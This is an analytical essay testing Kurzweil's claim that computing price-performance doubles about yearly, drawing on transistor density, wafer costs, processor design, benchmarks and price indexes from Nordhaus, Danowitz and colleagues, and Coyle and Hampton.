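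Flamm's history of Intel's factories supports the same conclusion. Intel left the main-memory business in 1985 and fell behind the memory makers, trailing them by two years in 1989 and three in 1991. It then introduced a new node every two years and caught up in 1997. So Intel's manufacturing was speeding up during the period when Tuomi found that transistor counts grew most slowly.

Kurzweil's list of record-holding chips is better than Tuomi's plot for showing what a manufacturer can build, and it is close to what Moore counted in 1975. But it doesn't show what a buyer gets for a dollar, since leading chips can increase in price as well as size. It is also bound to look smoother than the market, because a record can never fall. Tuomi's plot is closer to the range of chips on sale, but it also leaves out price, and without sales figures it gives a rare version as much weight as a popular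 one.

*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) found that transistor counts per processor still followed their earlier exponential trend. The data had become harder to collect, with a gap from 2014 to 2017 because Intel had stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes. AMD's large new processors filled in the later years. The paper also found that finer lines alone could no longer keep up with Moore's law, and that the largest graphics processors (GPUs) were growing in area.

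The record transistor count has kept growing at the same pace since then. *Too cheap to matter* (2026) reports that today's most advanced chips have over 200 billion transistors. The Pentium 4 had 42 million, so the count has doubled a little over 12 times in at most 26 years, or about once every 25 months. However, this compares a desktop processor with much larger and more expensive devices, some of which join several pieces of silicon in one package.

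### Density since 2014

Growth in transistor density has slowed. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* estimates the smallest possible transistor footprint at each node by multiplying the distance between wires by the distance between gates. On this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002 and then a little more slowly until 2009. A new fin-shaped transistor that stands up from the silicon kept the trend going for about another decade, but density levels off markedly at the 2 nm node.

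Other estimates also point to a slowdown. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) puts the doubling time of density at more than three years. In September 2023, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, claimed a doubling every two years, but a few months later he said it was "closer to every 3 years now".

Density figures for individual nodes are uncertain. For TSMC's step from 5 nm to 3 nm, which took about two years, the midpoints of PhoneArena's ranges give a 37 percent gain in density, or a doubling time of 53 months. A table on the website Live in the Future gives 70 percent, or 31 months. The same table gives only 23 percent for the three years from 3 nm to 2 nm, a pace at which density would take ten years to double.

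Density growth has slowed most for memory on the processor. TSMC's standard cache cell took up 0.021 square micrometres at both 5 nm and N3E, its main 3 nm process, before shrinking modestly at 2 nm. A chip that is mostly cache therefore gained much less density from 3 nm than the headline figure. Separate memory chips have improved faster, with the density of prototypes growing about tenfold every 11 years from 1999 to 2023, or doubling about every 40 months, according to the circuit-board supplier ALLPCB.

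The slowdown is mainly due to the light used to print chips. For over a decade manufacturers had to use a wavelength of 193 nm, because the machines for a much shorter one were not ready. *Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling* (2015) describes the techniques they used to print finer patterns with it, all of which added steps and cost. By 2020 they had machines that use 13.5 nm light, but each costs over $100 million, and the latest version reportedly costs $275 million.

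The roadmap has slipped too. It once gave 2028 as the date for a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 8 nm, and *The pace of progress 4 years later* reports that the date is now 2033. The roadmap's 5 nm chips of 2020 had wires with a half-pitch of 18 nm. If the 8 nm figure refers to the same wires, line width will halve in about 11 years, half as fast as in Kurzweil's data. Engineers now save space in other ways, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the chip.

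According to Soft Machines, the 2023 roadmap projects one more big step, around 2031, when manufacturers will stack one transistor on top of another and roughly double the density. After that, dimensions stop shrinking and density can rise only by adding layers. In Flamm's identity, an extra layer reduces the area per transistor but increases the processing cost per unit of silicon area, so stacking won't necessarily make transistors cheaper the way finer lines did.

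### Whether transistors still get cheaper

A transistor gets cheaper only if density grows faster than the price of a processed wafer, which now rises quickly. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* puts that price at under $5,000 ten years ago and $18,000 to $20,000 at 3 nm. Larger wafers no longer offset the increase, because wafer size last changed in about 2002 and the larger wafer that the industry expected at 22 nm never arrived.

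Live in the Future estimates wafer price and transistor density for every TSMC node since 2004. By its estimates, the cost of a billion transistors fell from $11.30 in 2004 to $2.77 in 2011, halving every 41 months. It then fell to $0.97 by 2022, halving every 87 months. Density grew about equally fast in both periods, so the slowdown comes entirely from wafer prices, which doubled about every four years in the second period. At 2 nm the cost rises 22 percent, to $1.18.

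That rise depends on a wafer price of $30,000. Design & Reuse and TechSpot's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* both give this figure, but PhoneArena's *Great news for phone buyers* reports only $22,000 to $24,000. With a 23 percent gain in density, the cost per transistor rises only if a wafer costs more than about $24,600. At $30,000, each transistor costs 22 percent more, and at $22,000 to $24,000 it costs 2 to 10 percent less. TSMC negotiates its prices privately, so all of these figures come from press reports, and several may repeat the same rumour.

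The density estimates are also uncertain. Given the wafer prices in the table and PhoneArena's density ranges, the cost per transistor could have fallen by as much as 26 percent or risen by as much as 12 percent between 5 nm and 3 nm.

The industry analyst Bajarin (2026) is more definite in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*. In his model, the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip rises from about $5.40 at 5 nm to about $11 at A16, TSMC's 1.6 nm process. He considers the upward trend more reliable than the exact figures. His 5 nm figure is four times the one from Live in the Future, which divides the wafer price by the best possible density over the whole wafer, as if every chip worked. Bajarin includes the chips lost to defects, which add a lot to the cost of very large chips. He sells the full model to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it. But he estimates that capacity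 for 50,000 wafers a month requires an investment of $16 billion at 5 nm and $28 to $30 billion at 2 nm and A16, which makes a rising transistor cost plausible.

3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* dates the end of the decline much earlier, to 28 nm, a node from 2011. A reader's comment there quotes Eben Upton, who runs the computer maker Raspberry Pi, as saying in 2019 that 28 nm had the "lowest cost per transistor". This conflicts with the table, where the cost falls another 65 percent between 28 nm and 3 nm. But Upton was choosing a process for a small, cheap computer, and the table's gain assumes perfect yield, so defects and design costs could well cancel it.

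The market also includes older chips, however. *Too cheap to matter* points out that these stay extremely cheap because their factories need little or no new investment, and that the same will be true of today's advanced nodes in a few years. So the average price of a transistor, which Kurzweil plotted, can keep falling for a while after the cost at the leading edge has stopped falling.

Memory prices suggest that the average rate of improvement has also slowed sharply. Bergal's *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* found that from 2010 the price of main memory fell 15 percent a year in one dataset and 12 percent in another. At those rates, the price halves every 51 or 65 months, compared with every 16 to 18 months between 1974 and 1985.

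The doubling times (halving times for line width, prices and costs) are:

| Measure | Then | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | 65 months | about 11 years, if the roadmap holds |
| Transistor density | 26 to 32 months | 36 months or more |
| Transistors on the leading chip | 24 months | about 25 months, on larger and costlier devices |
| Price or cost per transistor | 19 months | 87 months from 2011 to 2022, then flat or rising |
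| Price of main memory | 16 to 18 months | 51 to 65 months |
| Clock speed | 41 months | about 29 years |
| Cost of a transistor cycle | 13 months | about 70 months |

The last figure combines the 87 months for transistor cost with the 29 years for clock speed. It describes the newest process at each date and uses estimates from Live in the Future up to 2022. If the higher wafer prices for 2 nm are correct, transistor cycles on the newest process have since stopped getting cheaper.

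## Processor design: how transistors become completed instructions

In Kurzweil's figures, processor design adds only one doubling in about 11 years to the growth in transistor cycles. Designers sped up processors much faster than that, but largely by using more transistors, so the work done per transistor cycle fell. Transistor cycles per dollar doubled every 13 months, but completed instructions per dollar doubled only every 16 to 20 months.

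### How designers speed up a processor

A processor fetches each instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. If each of these four steps takes one clock tick and the processor finishes one instruction before starting the next, it completes one every four ticks. With pipelining, it works on four instructions at once, each at a different step, and can complete one per tick.

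Designers also added steps to raise the clock speed. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012), a study of processors since 1971, reports that Intel's 80386 of 1985 had two steps and a later version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Programs often choose between two paths, and the processor guesses which one comes next instead of waiting to find out. A wrong guess wastes more time in a longer pipeline. If one instruction in five is such a choice and the processor guesses wrongly 5 percent of the time, wasting 3 ticks per wrong guess adds an average of 0.03 ticks per instruction. Wasting 20 ticks adds 0.2.

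Caches make up for slow main memory, which has sped up by only about 10 percent a year, a doubling every seven years, according to course slides from the OpenPOWER Foundation, an industry group. The share of data requests that a cache can't serve falls only with the square root of its size, so halving that share takes a cache four times as large. Danowitz and colleagues calculate that a processor needs this fourfold increase each time its clock speed doubles, just to keep the share of time it spends waiting for data constant.

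A processor with several execution units can also complete several instructions in one tick. Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research labs, gave an example in *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies*. Copying A to B and C to D takes four instructions: load A, store it in B, load C, store it in D. A processor that starts one instruction per tick needs four ticks. One that can start two per tick, but only in the written order, needs three, because it can't store A before it has loaded it. One that can also change the order needs two, because it can load A and C together and then store both. More units would not help, because each store still has to wait for its load.

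Wider words let one instruction do the work of several. A processor with 16-bit words needs two additions to add a pair of 32-bit numbers, and four multiplications plus some additions to multiply them. Later processors also have instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once.

Finally, designers can put several cores on a chip, each of which runs its own program or its own part of a program. Pollack compared the cost and gain of most of these changes at the end of the 1990s:

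| Change | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| New core design on the same manufacturing process | 2 to 3 times the area | 1.5 to 1.7 times the speed on whole-number programs |
| 256-kilobyte cache moved onto the chip, with better buffers | about 12.6 million transistors | 12% on whole-number programs, 20% on programs that calculate with fractions |
| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | under 10% more area | 1.5 to 4 times the speed on multimedia and 3D routines |
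| One core running several streams of instructions | about 10% more logic | over 30% more total work |
| A second core | about twice the area | nearly twice the total work |

The transistor count for the cache assumes the usual six transistors per bit. The last two rows show expected values, since Intel did not yet sell such chips.

### A formula for instructions per dollar

Price-performance, measured in completed instructions, is the product of three factors:

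instructions per second per dollar = transistors per dollar × clock speed × instructions per tick per transistor

The first two factors multiply to give Kurzweil's transistor cycles per dollar. The third measures how effectively the processor turns those cycles into completed instructions. The formula is exact for any one chip because the number of transistors cancels out.

Tuomi's figures for the Intel 8088 (12 ticks per instruction) and for Pentium 4-era processors (three or more instructions per tick) give an estimate of the third factor. The 8088 had about 29,000 transistors.

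| | Intel 8088 (1979) | Pentium 4 (2000) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 29,000 | 42 million | 1,450-fold rise |
| Instructions per tick | 0.083 | 3 | 36-fold rise |
| Instructions per tick per million transistors | 2.9 | 0.07 | 40-fold fall |

The Pentium 4's 42 million transistors were enough for about 1,450 copies of the 8088. Together, those copies would have completed 120 instructions per clock tick, while the Pentium 4 completed three. Designers had good reason to build one fast processor, because a single program could not have kept 1,450 separate processors busy, but buyers still paid for all the transistors.

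A 40-fold fall in 21 years is one halving every 47 months. By the combination rule, this lengthens the 13-month doubling time of transistor cycles per dollar to about 17.5 months. Processor design therefore reduces Kurzweil's total growth rate by about a quarter, whereas he assumed design would add to it.

Even this estimate is probably too favorable to the Pentium 4, because the 8088's 12 ticks are an average and the three instructions per tick are closer to a best case. Pollack observed that few programs kept all of a processor's units busy for much of the time. If the Pentium 4 averaged one instruction per tick on ordinary programs, which is a plausible guess, the fall was 120-fold, or one halving every 36 months. Price-performance would then have doubled slightly more often than every 20 months.

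Leaving out the Pentium 4's main cache would reduce the fall from 40-fold to 28-fold. That cache held 256 kilobytes, which takes 12.6 million transistors, or 30 percent of the chip's total. Smaller memories on the chip add somewhat more, though Tuomi's claim that most of the transistors were cache still looks too high. But the cache belongs in the count, because Kurzweil's price per transistor covers every transistor on the chip.

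### Pollack's rule

The fall in work per transistor follows Pollack's rule, under which the speed of a single core grows roughly with the square root of its area or transistor count. Pollack found it by comparing each Intel design with the one before it on the same manufacturing process, which excludes the gains from smaller transistors. The 486 took up 3.1 times the area of the 386, the Pentium 3.2 times the area of the 486, and the Pentium Pro 2.1 times the area of the Pentium. He estimated that a new design with two to three times the area was 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, close to the square roots of 2 and 3, which are 1.4 and 1.7.

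Designers first use the easiest opportunities to run instructions in parallel. After that, the processor has to search further ahead for instructions that don't depend on one another, and it discards more work when a prediction is wrong.

If speed grows with the square root of the transistor count, as the rule predicts, then the third factor in the formula, speed per transistor, is inversely proportional to that square root. With transistor counts doubling every 24 months, speed per transistor halves every 48 months, almost exactly the rate between the 8088 and the Pentium 4. Danowitz and colleagues tested the rule on their database and found that speed grew with core area to the power 0.46, close to the predicted 0.5. It grew with transistor count only to the power 0.37, so doubling the transistors made a core 29 percent faster instead of the predicted 41 percent, and speed per transistor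 halved about every 38 months.

Pollack's rule may even understate the loss, because the speeds it compares include gains from the faster clocks that designers achieved with longer pipelines. Kurzweil already counted those gains under clock speed.

Wider words make up for part of the 40-fold fall. The 8088 worked on 16 bits at a time and the Pentium 4 on 32, so an instruction on the later chip could do twice as much. Counting each Pentium 4 instruction as two cuts the fall to 20-fold and shortens the doubling time of price-performance from 17.5 months to about 16. If the Pentium 4 averaged one instruction per tick, the same adjustment shortens the doubling time from nearly 20 months to about 18. But a program that only handles small numbers gains nothing from wider words.

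Word length made a bigger difference in the 1970s. Intel's 4004 of 1971 worked on four bits at a time. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018) gives its speed as 92,000 instructions per second, while Danowitz and colleagues give 60,000. At its clock speed of 740 kHz, that is one instruction every 8 or 12 ticks. The 92,000 figure probably assumes that every instruction is of the shortest kind. Between the 4004 and the 8088, instructions per tick per transistor fell 12- to 19-fold, but words became four times as long, so the number of bits handled per tick per transistor fell only three- to fivefold.

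### Kurzweil's own figures for delivered speed

Kurzweil also measured completed instructions, and their doubling time was well over a year. In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, he compared an IBM 7094, a mainframe of the kind he had used at MIT in 1967, with his 2003 notebook. Price-performance had doubled 22 times in 36 years, or once every 19.6 months. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) counted 24 doublings since his student days "just in terms of MIPS", or millions of instructions per second. Counted from 1967, that is one every 19.5 months. Both are close to what the formula gives if the Pentium 4 averaged one instruction per tick, though the agreement is partly luck, since the machines and dates differ.

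Kurzweil also found that processor speed in instructions per second, without regard to price, doubled every 1.8 years, or about 22 months. In his trends for Intel's chips, transistor counts doubled every 24 months and clock speeds every 41, so the transistor cycles on a chip doubled every 15 months. Because instructions per second doubled only every 22 months, the number of instructions completed per transistor cycle halved about every 51 months. His data therefore show the same loss as the comparison of the 8088 with the Pentium 4.

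Tuomi found that the same measure doubled more slowly, in a little over three years, but his estimate also covers the cheaper and lower-power versions that Intel sold of each design.

Kurzweil answers that counts of instructions leave out improvements in memory, word length and software. Doubling every year from 1967 to 2003 would make 36 doublings, 14 more than he measured, so the omitted improvements would have to account for a factor of about 16,000.

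Longer words cannot account for any of this. The IBM 7094 had 36-bit words, while notebook processors of 2003 generally worked with 32.

Memory could account for most of it. The 7094 held at most 32,768 words, or about 147 kilobytes. A notebook with 256 megabytes, a common size in 2003, had 1,800 times as much, or nearly 11 doublings. Multiplying this by the gain in speed gives about 33 doublings, one every 13 months. But the extra memory doesn't speed up a program that fits into 147 kilobytes. A program too large for the 7094's memory gains enormously, because the 7094 had to keep moving data to and from magnetic tape. Kurzweil is right to give memory some weight, since part of the notebook's price paid for it. But multiplying the full gain in memory by the gain in processor speed is valid only for tasks whose speed grows in proportion to memory.

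He is on firmer ground with software. The OpenPOWER Foundation slides break down the time a program takes in this way:

time per program = instructions per program × ticks per instruction × time per tick

A better compiler can lower the first factor by removing unnecessary instructions. The program then finishes sooner, although the processor still completes the same number of instructions per second. Instructions are a poor unit for comparing different kinds of processor, because one may need many simple instructions where another needs a few complex ones.

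### What benchmarks show

Timing real programs avoids this problem. SPEC, an industry body, publishes sets of test programs, and its results reflect compilers, word length and memory speed as well as the processor. John Hennessy and David Patterson use SPEC's whole-number tests in their computer architecture textbook to chart processor speed from 1978. The first three rows below come from its opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), and the last two come from the OpenPOWER Foundation slides.

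| Period | Growth in speed per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 22% | 42 months |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 20 months |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 40 months |
| 2011–2015 | about 10% | 87 months |
| From 2015 | about 3% | 23 years |

Even in the best period, speed doubled every 20 months. The chart follows the fastest processors and leaves out price, so it doesn't measure price-performance.

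Hennessy and Patterson attribute most of the growth in processor speed before 1986 to better technology, and the faster growth afterwards to design. The most important new idea was the RISC processor, whose simple instructions suit a pipeline well. If speed grew 52 percent a year and technology went on contributing 22 percent, design contributed about 25 percent (1.52 / 1.22 = 1.25), which alone would double speed every 38 months. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* also estimates that speed in 2003 was about 25 times what the earlier trend would have produced. Seventeen years of growth at 52 percent instead of 22 percent would give a factor of about 40, so actual growth may have been nearer to 47 percent a year, a doubling every 21 months.

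### How much came from manufacturing and how much from design

Danowitz and colleagues separated the two directly. They collected data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers and converted all speeds to the scale of the 2006 SPEC tests. Older processors had only earlier SPEC scores or ratings in instructions per second, which they converted using machines that had scores on two versions of the tests.

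They then estimated how fast each processor would run if built with newer technology, based on the delay of a standard small circuit, an inverter that drives four copies of itself. They assumed that halving this delay lets the clock run twice as fast. They also enlarged the cache fourfold for each doubling of clock speed, so that waiting for memory took the same share of the time. They ignored wiring delays, which makes the estimates slightly optimistic. The differences in speed that remained after this adjustment came from design and software.

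Manufacturing and design contributed almost equally to gains in processor speed. Design and software made processors about 100 times faster between the 80386 and the chips of about 25 years later. If faster transistors contributed another factor of 100, the total gain was about 10,000-fold, a doubling every 23 months. Either contribution alone would have doubled speed about every 45 months.

This is far more than Kurzweil's figures leave for design, but adding it to his total would count the same gain twice. Danowitz and colleagues attribute only faster transistors to manufacturing, and they count what designers did with the growing number of transistors as design. Kurzweil already counts the extra transistors themselves. Combining a 45-month doubling from design with a 13-month doubling of transistor cycles would give price-performance a doubling time of 10 months, faster than even Kurzweil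 claimed.

Their figures also confirm that work per transistor cycle fell. Over the same 25 years, the number of transistors on a chip grew 16,000-fold, and clock speeds rose about 200-fold before stalling after the Pentium 4. Transistor cycles per chip thus grew about 3.2 million-fold while speed grew 10,000-fold, so speed per transistor cycle fell 320-fold, halving every 36 months. This somewhat understates what the later chips can do, because the tests mainly use one core. The 80386's transistor count multiplied by 16,000 is about 4.4 billion, which probably means a large server chip with around ten cores. With all ten busy, speed per transistor cycle fell about 32-fold, halving every five years.

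Software also inflates the scores in ways that may not help ordinary users. One of the SPEC programs, which simulates a quantum computer, spends most of its time in a single loop. Danowitz and colleagues show that better compilers made it run 18 times faster on the same type of processor. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on twelve programs, so this one improvement raised it by about 27 percent. Many "single-core" scores also come from tests in which the compiler spread the work over several cores.

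### More cores instead of faster ones

In May 2004 Intel cancelled its newest single-core design to concentrate on chips with several cores, according to Preshing's *A Look Back at Single Threaded CPU Performance* (2012). Heat had become the limit on speed, and complex cores used a lot of energy. After adjusting for differences in manufacturing, Danowitz and colleagues found that the original Pentium still used substantially less energy per operation than later designs. According to Hennessy (2020), finding more independent instructions in one program had become difficult and inefficient, and the easy gains from adding cores soon ended because of Amdahl's law.

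Estimates of the slowdown differ. Bill Dally of Nvidia, which makes graphics processors and had a commercial interest in the matter, predicted that the speed of a single stream of instructions would grow 19 percent a year. Preshing reports that Dally later put the actual figure nearer to 5 percent, far below the 23 percent in the textbook. Part of the gap may come from compilers that spread SPEC programs over several cores. Danowitz and colleagues found that designs still kept improving after 2005, with each new generation faster on one core even at the same clock speed and cache size.

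The 3 percent annual growth in single-core speed from 2015 rests on data that probably end before 2020, so more recent processors may have done better. If that rate had held for ten years, a single core would have become about 1.3 times as fast. At the recent pace, the number of transistors on the leading chips grows about 28-fold in ten years. If those transistors were used for more cores of the same design, they could do up to 28 times as much work, provided the work divides among the cores. Pollack's rule does not apply to copies of a core, so work per transistor can stop falling. A buyer who keeps every core busy then gets the full benefit of cheaper transistor cycles, but the cost of those cycles on the newest manufacturing processes halved only about every 70 months between 2011 and 2022.

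Few programs can divide all their work among a processor's cores. Server processors now have more than a hundred cores, but a program that can divide 95 percent of its work runs only about 17 times as fast on 128 cores as on one. This is one reason Hennessy and Patterson, in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, look to hardware built for particular kinds of task for further gains.

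## Whole computers: calculations per dollar and quality-adjusted prices

Adding up the rates at separate levels can count some gains twice and miss others. The alternative is to measure whole machines, whose price and speed reflect the combined work of chip makers, processor designers and computer builders. One way is to work out how many calculations per second a dollar bought at each date. Economists instead build price indexes, which track what buyers paid for a computer of a given quality.

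### Kurzweil's century curve

Kurzweil divides each machine's speed in calculations per second by its price in constant dollars and plots the result against the date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line and a shortening doubling time bends the line upwards. His chart in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) covers 1939 to 2023 and shows the best price-performance achieved by each date. It starts with programmable computers to keep the machines comparable, though he adds that rough figures for older devices carry the trend back to at least the 1880s. *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), by an investor, extends the trend to 128 years.

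The method uses machines that people could buy and needs no assumption about how the levels of hardware and software combine. But a curve of record holders can never fall, even if the typical computer becomes worse value for money.

In 2003 Kurzweil claimed that the doubling time had fallen from three years at the start of the twentieth century to two around 1950 and then to one. But in his 2024 book he says price-performance doubles "about every sixteen months" and calls the plotted trend a roughly straight line, which would mean that the doubling time has hardly changed since 1939.

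His other figures are also consistent with a doubling time of 16 months. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, which is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years. It bought 1.6 trillion times as much as in 1959, which is 40.5 doublings in 64 years. The difference is 27 doublings between 1959 and 2005, or one every 20 months. So the doubling time shortened from 20 months to 16, much less than he had expected. Doubling every year from 2005 would have given a gain of about 260,000-fold, 23 times what he reports.

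### What counts as a calculation

The kind of calculation changes along the curve. Kurzweil's example for 1959 is DEC's PDP-1, which carried out about 100,000 operations per second and cost about $120,000, or some $1.2 million in 2023 dollars. That is about 0.08 operations per second per 2023 dollar. A 1.6-trillion-fold gain brings that to about 130 billion in 2023.

Only graphics processors and AI chips come near this number. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Nvidia's H100 as reaching it with 8-bit numbers and two consumer graphics cards as giving 50 to 80 billion. The post labels the cards' speeds as 8-bit, but they match the makers' figures for 32-bit arithmetic. These chips reach their rated speeds only when thousands of similar calculations can run side by side, whereas the PDP-1 could run any program at close to its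 rated speed.

Kurzweil overstates the speed of the modern computer he uses as an example by a factor of roughly 800. He credits a single virtual machine on Google's A3 service with 26 quintillion operations per second, but its eight H100s perform about 32 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. The larger figure fits a cluster of thousands of chips. His price-performance claim doesn't seem to depend on the example.

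Other researchers have tried to pin down the meaning of a calculation with a formula. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* gives his formula as

power = (6 + log2(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × time to add + time to multiply) / 8)

The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator is the number of bits each operation involves. Because memory enters as a logarithm, doubling it adds only one bit.

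Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published a different formula in 1966:

power = (word length − 7) × memory / (calculation time + input and output time)

In Knight's formula, doubling the memory doubles the computing power. Knight fitted the formula to the measured performance of machines of his time, so applying it to later ones is questionable, but doing so shows how much the result depends on the definition of computing power. In Kurzweil's comparison of an IBM 7094 with his 2003 notebook, the growth in memory and the slightly shorter words multiply computing power by 1.2 on Moravec's formula and by nearly 1,800 on Knight's, if operation times stay fixed. Adding Moravec's allowance to the gain in instructions per dollar leaves the doubling time at about 19 months, while adding Knight's shortens it to 13.

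### Nordhaus's two centuries

Nordhaus linked several such measures into one series. He used addition times for the oldest devices, formulas and instruction rates for machines from the 1940s on, and benchmark tests for modern computers. His unit is the computing power of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He collected price and performance data for 253 devices, ending with the personal computers of 2006.

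He also estimates what it costs to use a machine, whereas Kurzweil uses the purchase price. His estimate assumes a real interest rate of 10 percent, depreciation of 10 percent a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and it includes running costs. Running costs matter most for old machines that needed a lot of power or staff.

Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, so a price that halves every year declines at 69.3 percent per year. The halving time in months is therefore 12 × 69.3 divided by his rate.

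| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing (logarithmic) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months |

The last two rows are the best independent evidence for Kurzweil's claim. For about twenty years the cost of computing halved roughly every year, and the apparent slowdown after 1995 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

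The earlier rows don't fit the claim that the doubling time has shortened steadily. The cost of computing barely fell before 1945, whereas Kurzweil says it was halving every three years at the start of the century. Nordhaus warns that estimates for the oldest machines can differ threefold, but that is less than two doublings and cannot account for the difference. After the war the halving time lengthened for three decades, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

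Part of the rapid fall in the cost of computing after 1985 may be due to a change in the mix of machines sampled. The fastest processors doubled in speed about every 20 months between 1986 and 2003. For the cost of computing to halve every 11 to 14 months, the price of a machine would also have had to halve every 25 to 45 months. Personal computers probably did not get cheaper that fast, but a sample that moves from expensive machines to mass-produced ones would show such a drop. Buyers who could switch did save that money, but only once.

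Linking the measures together seems to have introduced little error. As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper, compared with 410 billion times in the linked series. The two figures differ by only a fifth of a doubling, out of more than 38 doublings.

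Over short periods, though, benchmarks can disagree badly. Nordhaus compared 30 personal computers that had scores on two tests between December 1998 and November 1999. Performance per dollar was doubling every 22 months on SYSmark98 and every 35 months on WorldBench. The gap appeared even in results for the same program, Microsoft Excel, and the publishers could not explain it. So Tuomi's complaint that a computer's speed depends on the test is fair, even for two tests of ordinary office work.

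Other series give longer doubling times. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found instructions per second per dollar growing tenfold every 5.6 years, or doubling every 20 months. AI Impacts also noticed that the scale on a chart in an earlier version of Nordhaus's study differs from Moravec's by about seven orders of magnitude. Such an error shifts the whole curve up or down but doesn't change the doubling time.

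AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found much slower improvement in later years. The 95th percentile of performance per dollar doubled every 44 months (3.7 years), with no sign of a change by early 2017. Estimates based on manufacturers' theoretical speeds gave a doubling every 36 to 58 months (a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years).

### The 2003 notebook and the machines of 2023

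Kurzweil's 2003 comparison can be used to test his claim on later machines. His notebook cost $2,000, or about $3,300 in 2023 dollars, and ran about 1 billion instructions per second. If computing per dollar had doubled every 12 months, $3,300 would have bought about a million times as much computing in 2023. Doubling every 19 months, close to the rate he had measured since 1967, would have given about 6,000 times as much.

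A fast notebook of 2023 had a processor with up to 24 cores. If each core ran at 4 GHz and completed three instructions per tick, which is generous, the processor would complete about 290 billion instructions per second, only 290 times as many as in 2003. Longer words could double the gain for some programs, but the gain would still be only about a tenth of what a 19-month doubling time predicts.

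Adding a graphics processor greatly changes the result. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the larger consumer card in the LessWrong table, cost $1,600, which leaves $1,700 for the rest of a desktop computer. The card can carry out up to 83 trillion operations per second, 83,000 times the notebook's figure.

This comparison overstates the gain, because it compares the newer machine's theoretical peak with the instructions the older one completed. A notebook processor of 2003 could also work on several numbers at once. At 1.6 GHz and four operations per clock cycle, its peak was about 6.4 billion operations per second. Comparing the two peaks gives a 13,000-fold gain.

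| What about $3,300 bought in 2023 | Gain since 2003 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at 12 months | 1,000,000-fold | 12 months |
| Prediction at 16 months | 33,000-fold | 16 months |
| Prediction at 19 months | 6,300-fold | 19 months |
| Notebook without a graphics processor | 290-fold | 29 months |
| Desktop with a graphics processor, its peak against instructions completed in 2003 | 83,000-fold | 15 months |
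| The same desktop, peak against peak | 13,000-fold | 18 months |

Comparing the notebook with an AI chip gives the doubling time closest to one year. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Its 8-bit operations per dollar are about 430,000 times the notebook's instructions per dollar, which is a doubling every 13 months. But this comparison leaves out the price of the computer around the chip and treats an 8-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. It also uses a manufacturer's figure that assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. Counting each 8-bit operation as a quarter of a 32-bit one and removing that assumption lengthens the doubling time to 15 months.

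The test therefore rules out a 12-month doubling time for ordinary programs, and only work that suits a graphics processor or AI chip comes close to it. Kurzweil can fairly answer that this fits his theory, in which a new technology takes over when the old one slows. But earlier changes, such as the one from vacuum tubes to transistors, sped up every program. Most of a word processor's work cannot run on a graphics card, so its user got something much closer to the 290-fold gain.

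### Processor prices since 2000

The notebook calculation relies on an assumed number of instructions per tick. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, instead used measured performance to extend Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They took "speed" and "rate" scores from the SPEC tests, each in one version for whole numbers and one for fractions. Speed scores measure how long a computer takes over one task, and rate scores measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. Coyle and Hampton matched the scores to release prices, corrected the prices for inflation and fitted trends that could change in 2005 and 2015.

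Coyle and Hampton label the rates in their tables as percentages, but the rates are base-10 logarithms, so a listed decline of 25.4 percent is a price fall of 44 percent a year. The table below gives the corresponding halving times.

| Cost of computing on processor chips | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks at once, whole numbers | 14 months | 33 months | 71 months |
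| Many tasks at once, fractions | 14 months | 35 months | 87 months |
| One task, whole numbers | 33 months | 58 months | about 150 months, or no fall at all |
| One task, fractions | 23 months | 43 months | cost rose |
| Graphics processors, fractions | no data | 25 months | 44 months |

For a buyer with enough work to fill every core, prices in the first five years of the century fell nearly as fast as Kurzweil claimed. Then the halving time more than doubled, and after 2015 it doubled again. Progress in the graphics processors also slowed. Their two rates average close to the 30 months that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, gives for general graphics processors.

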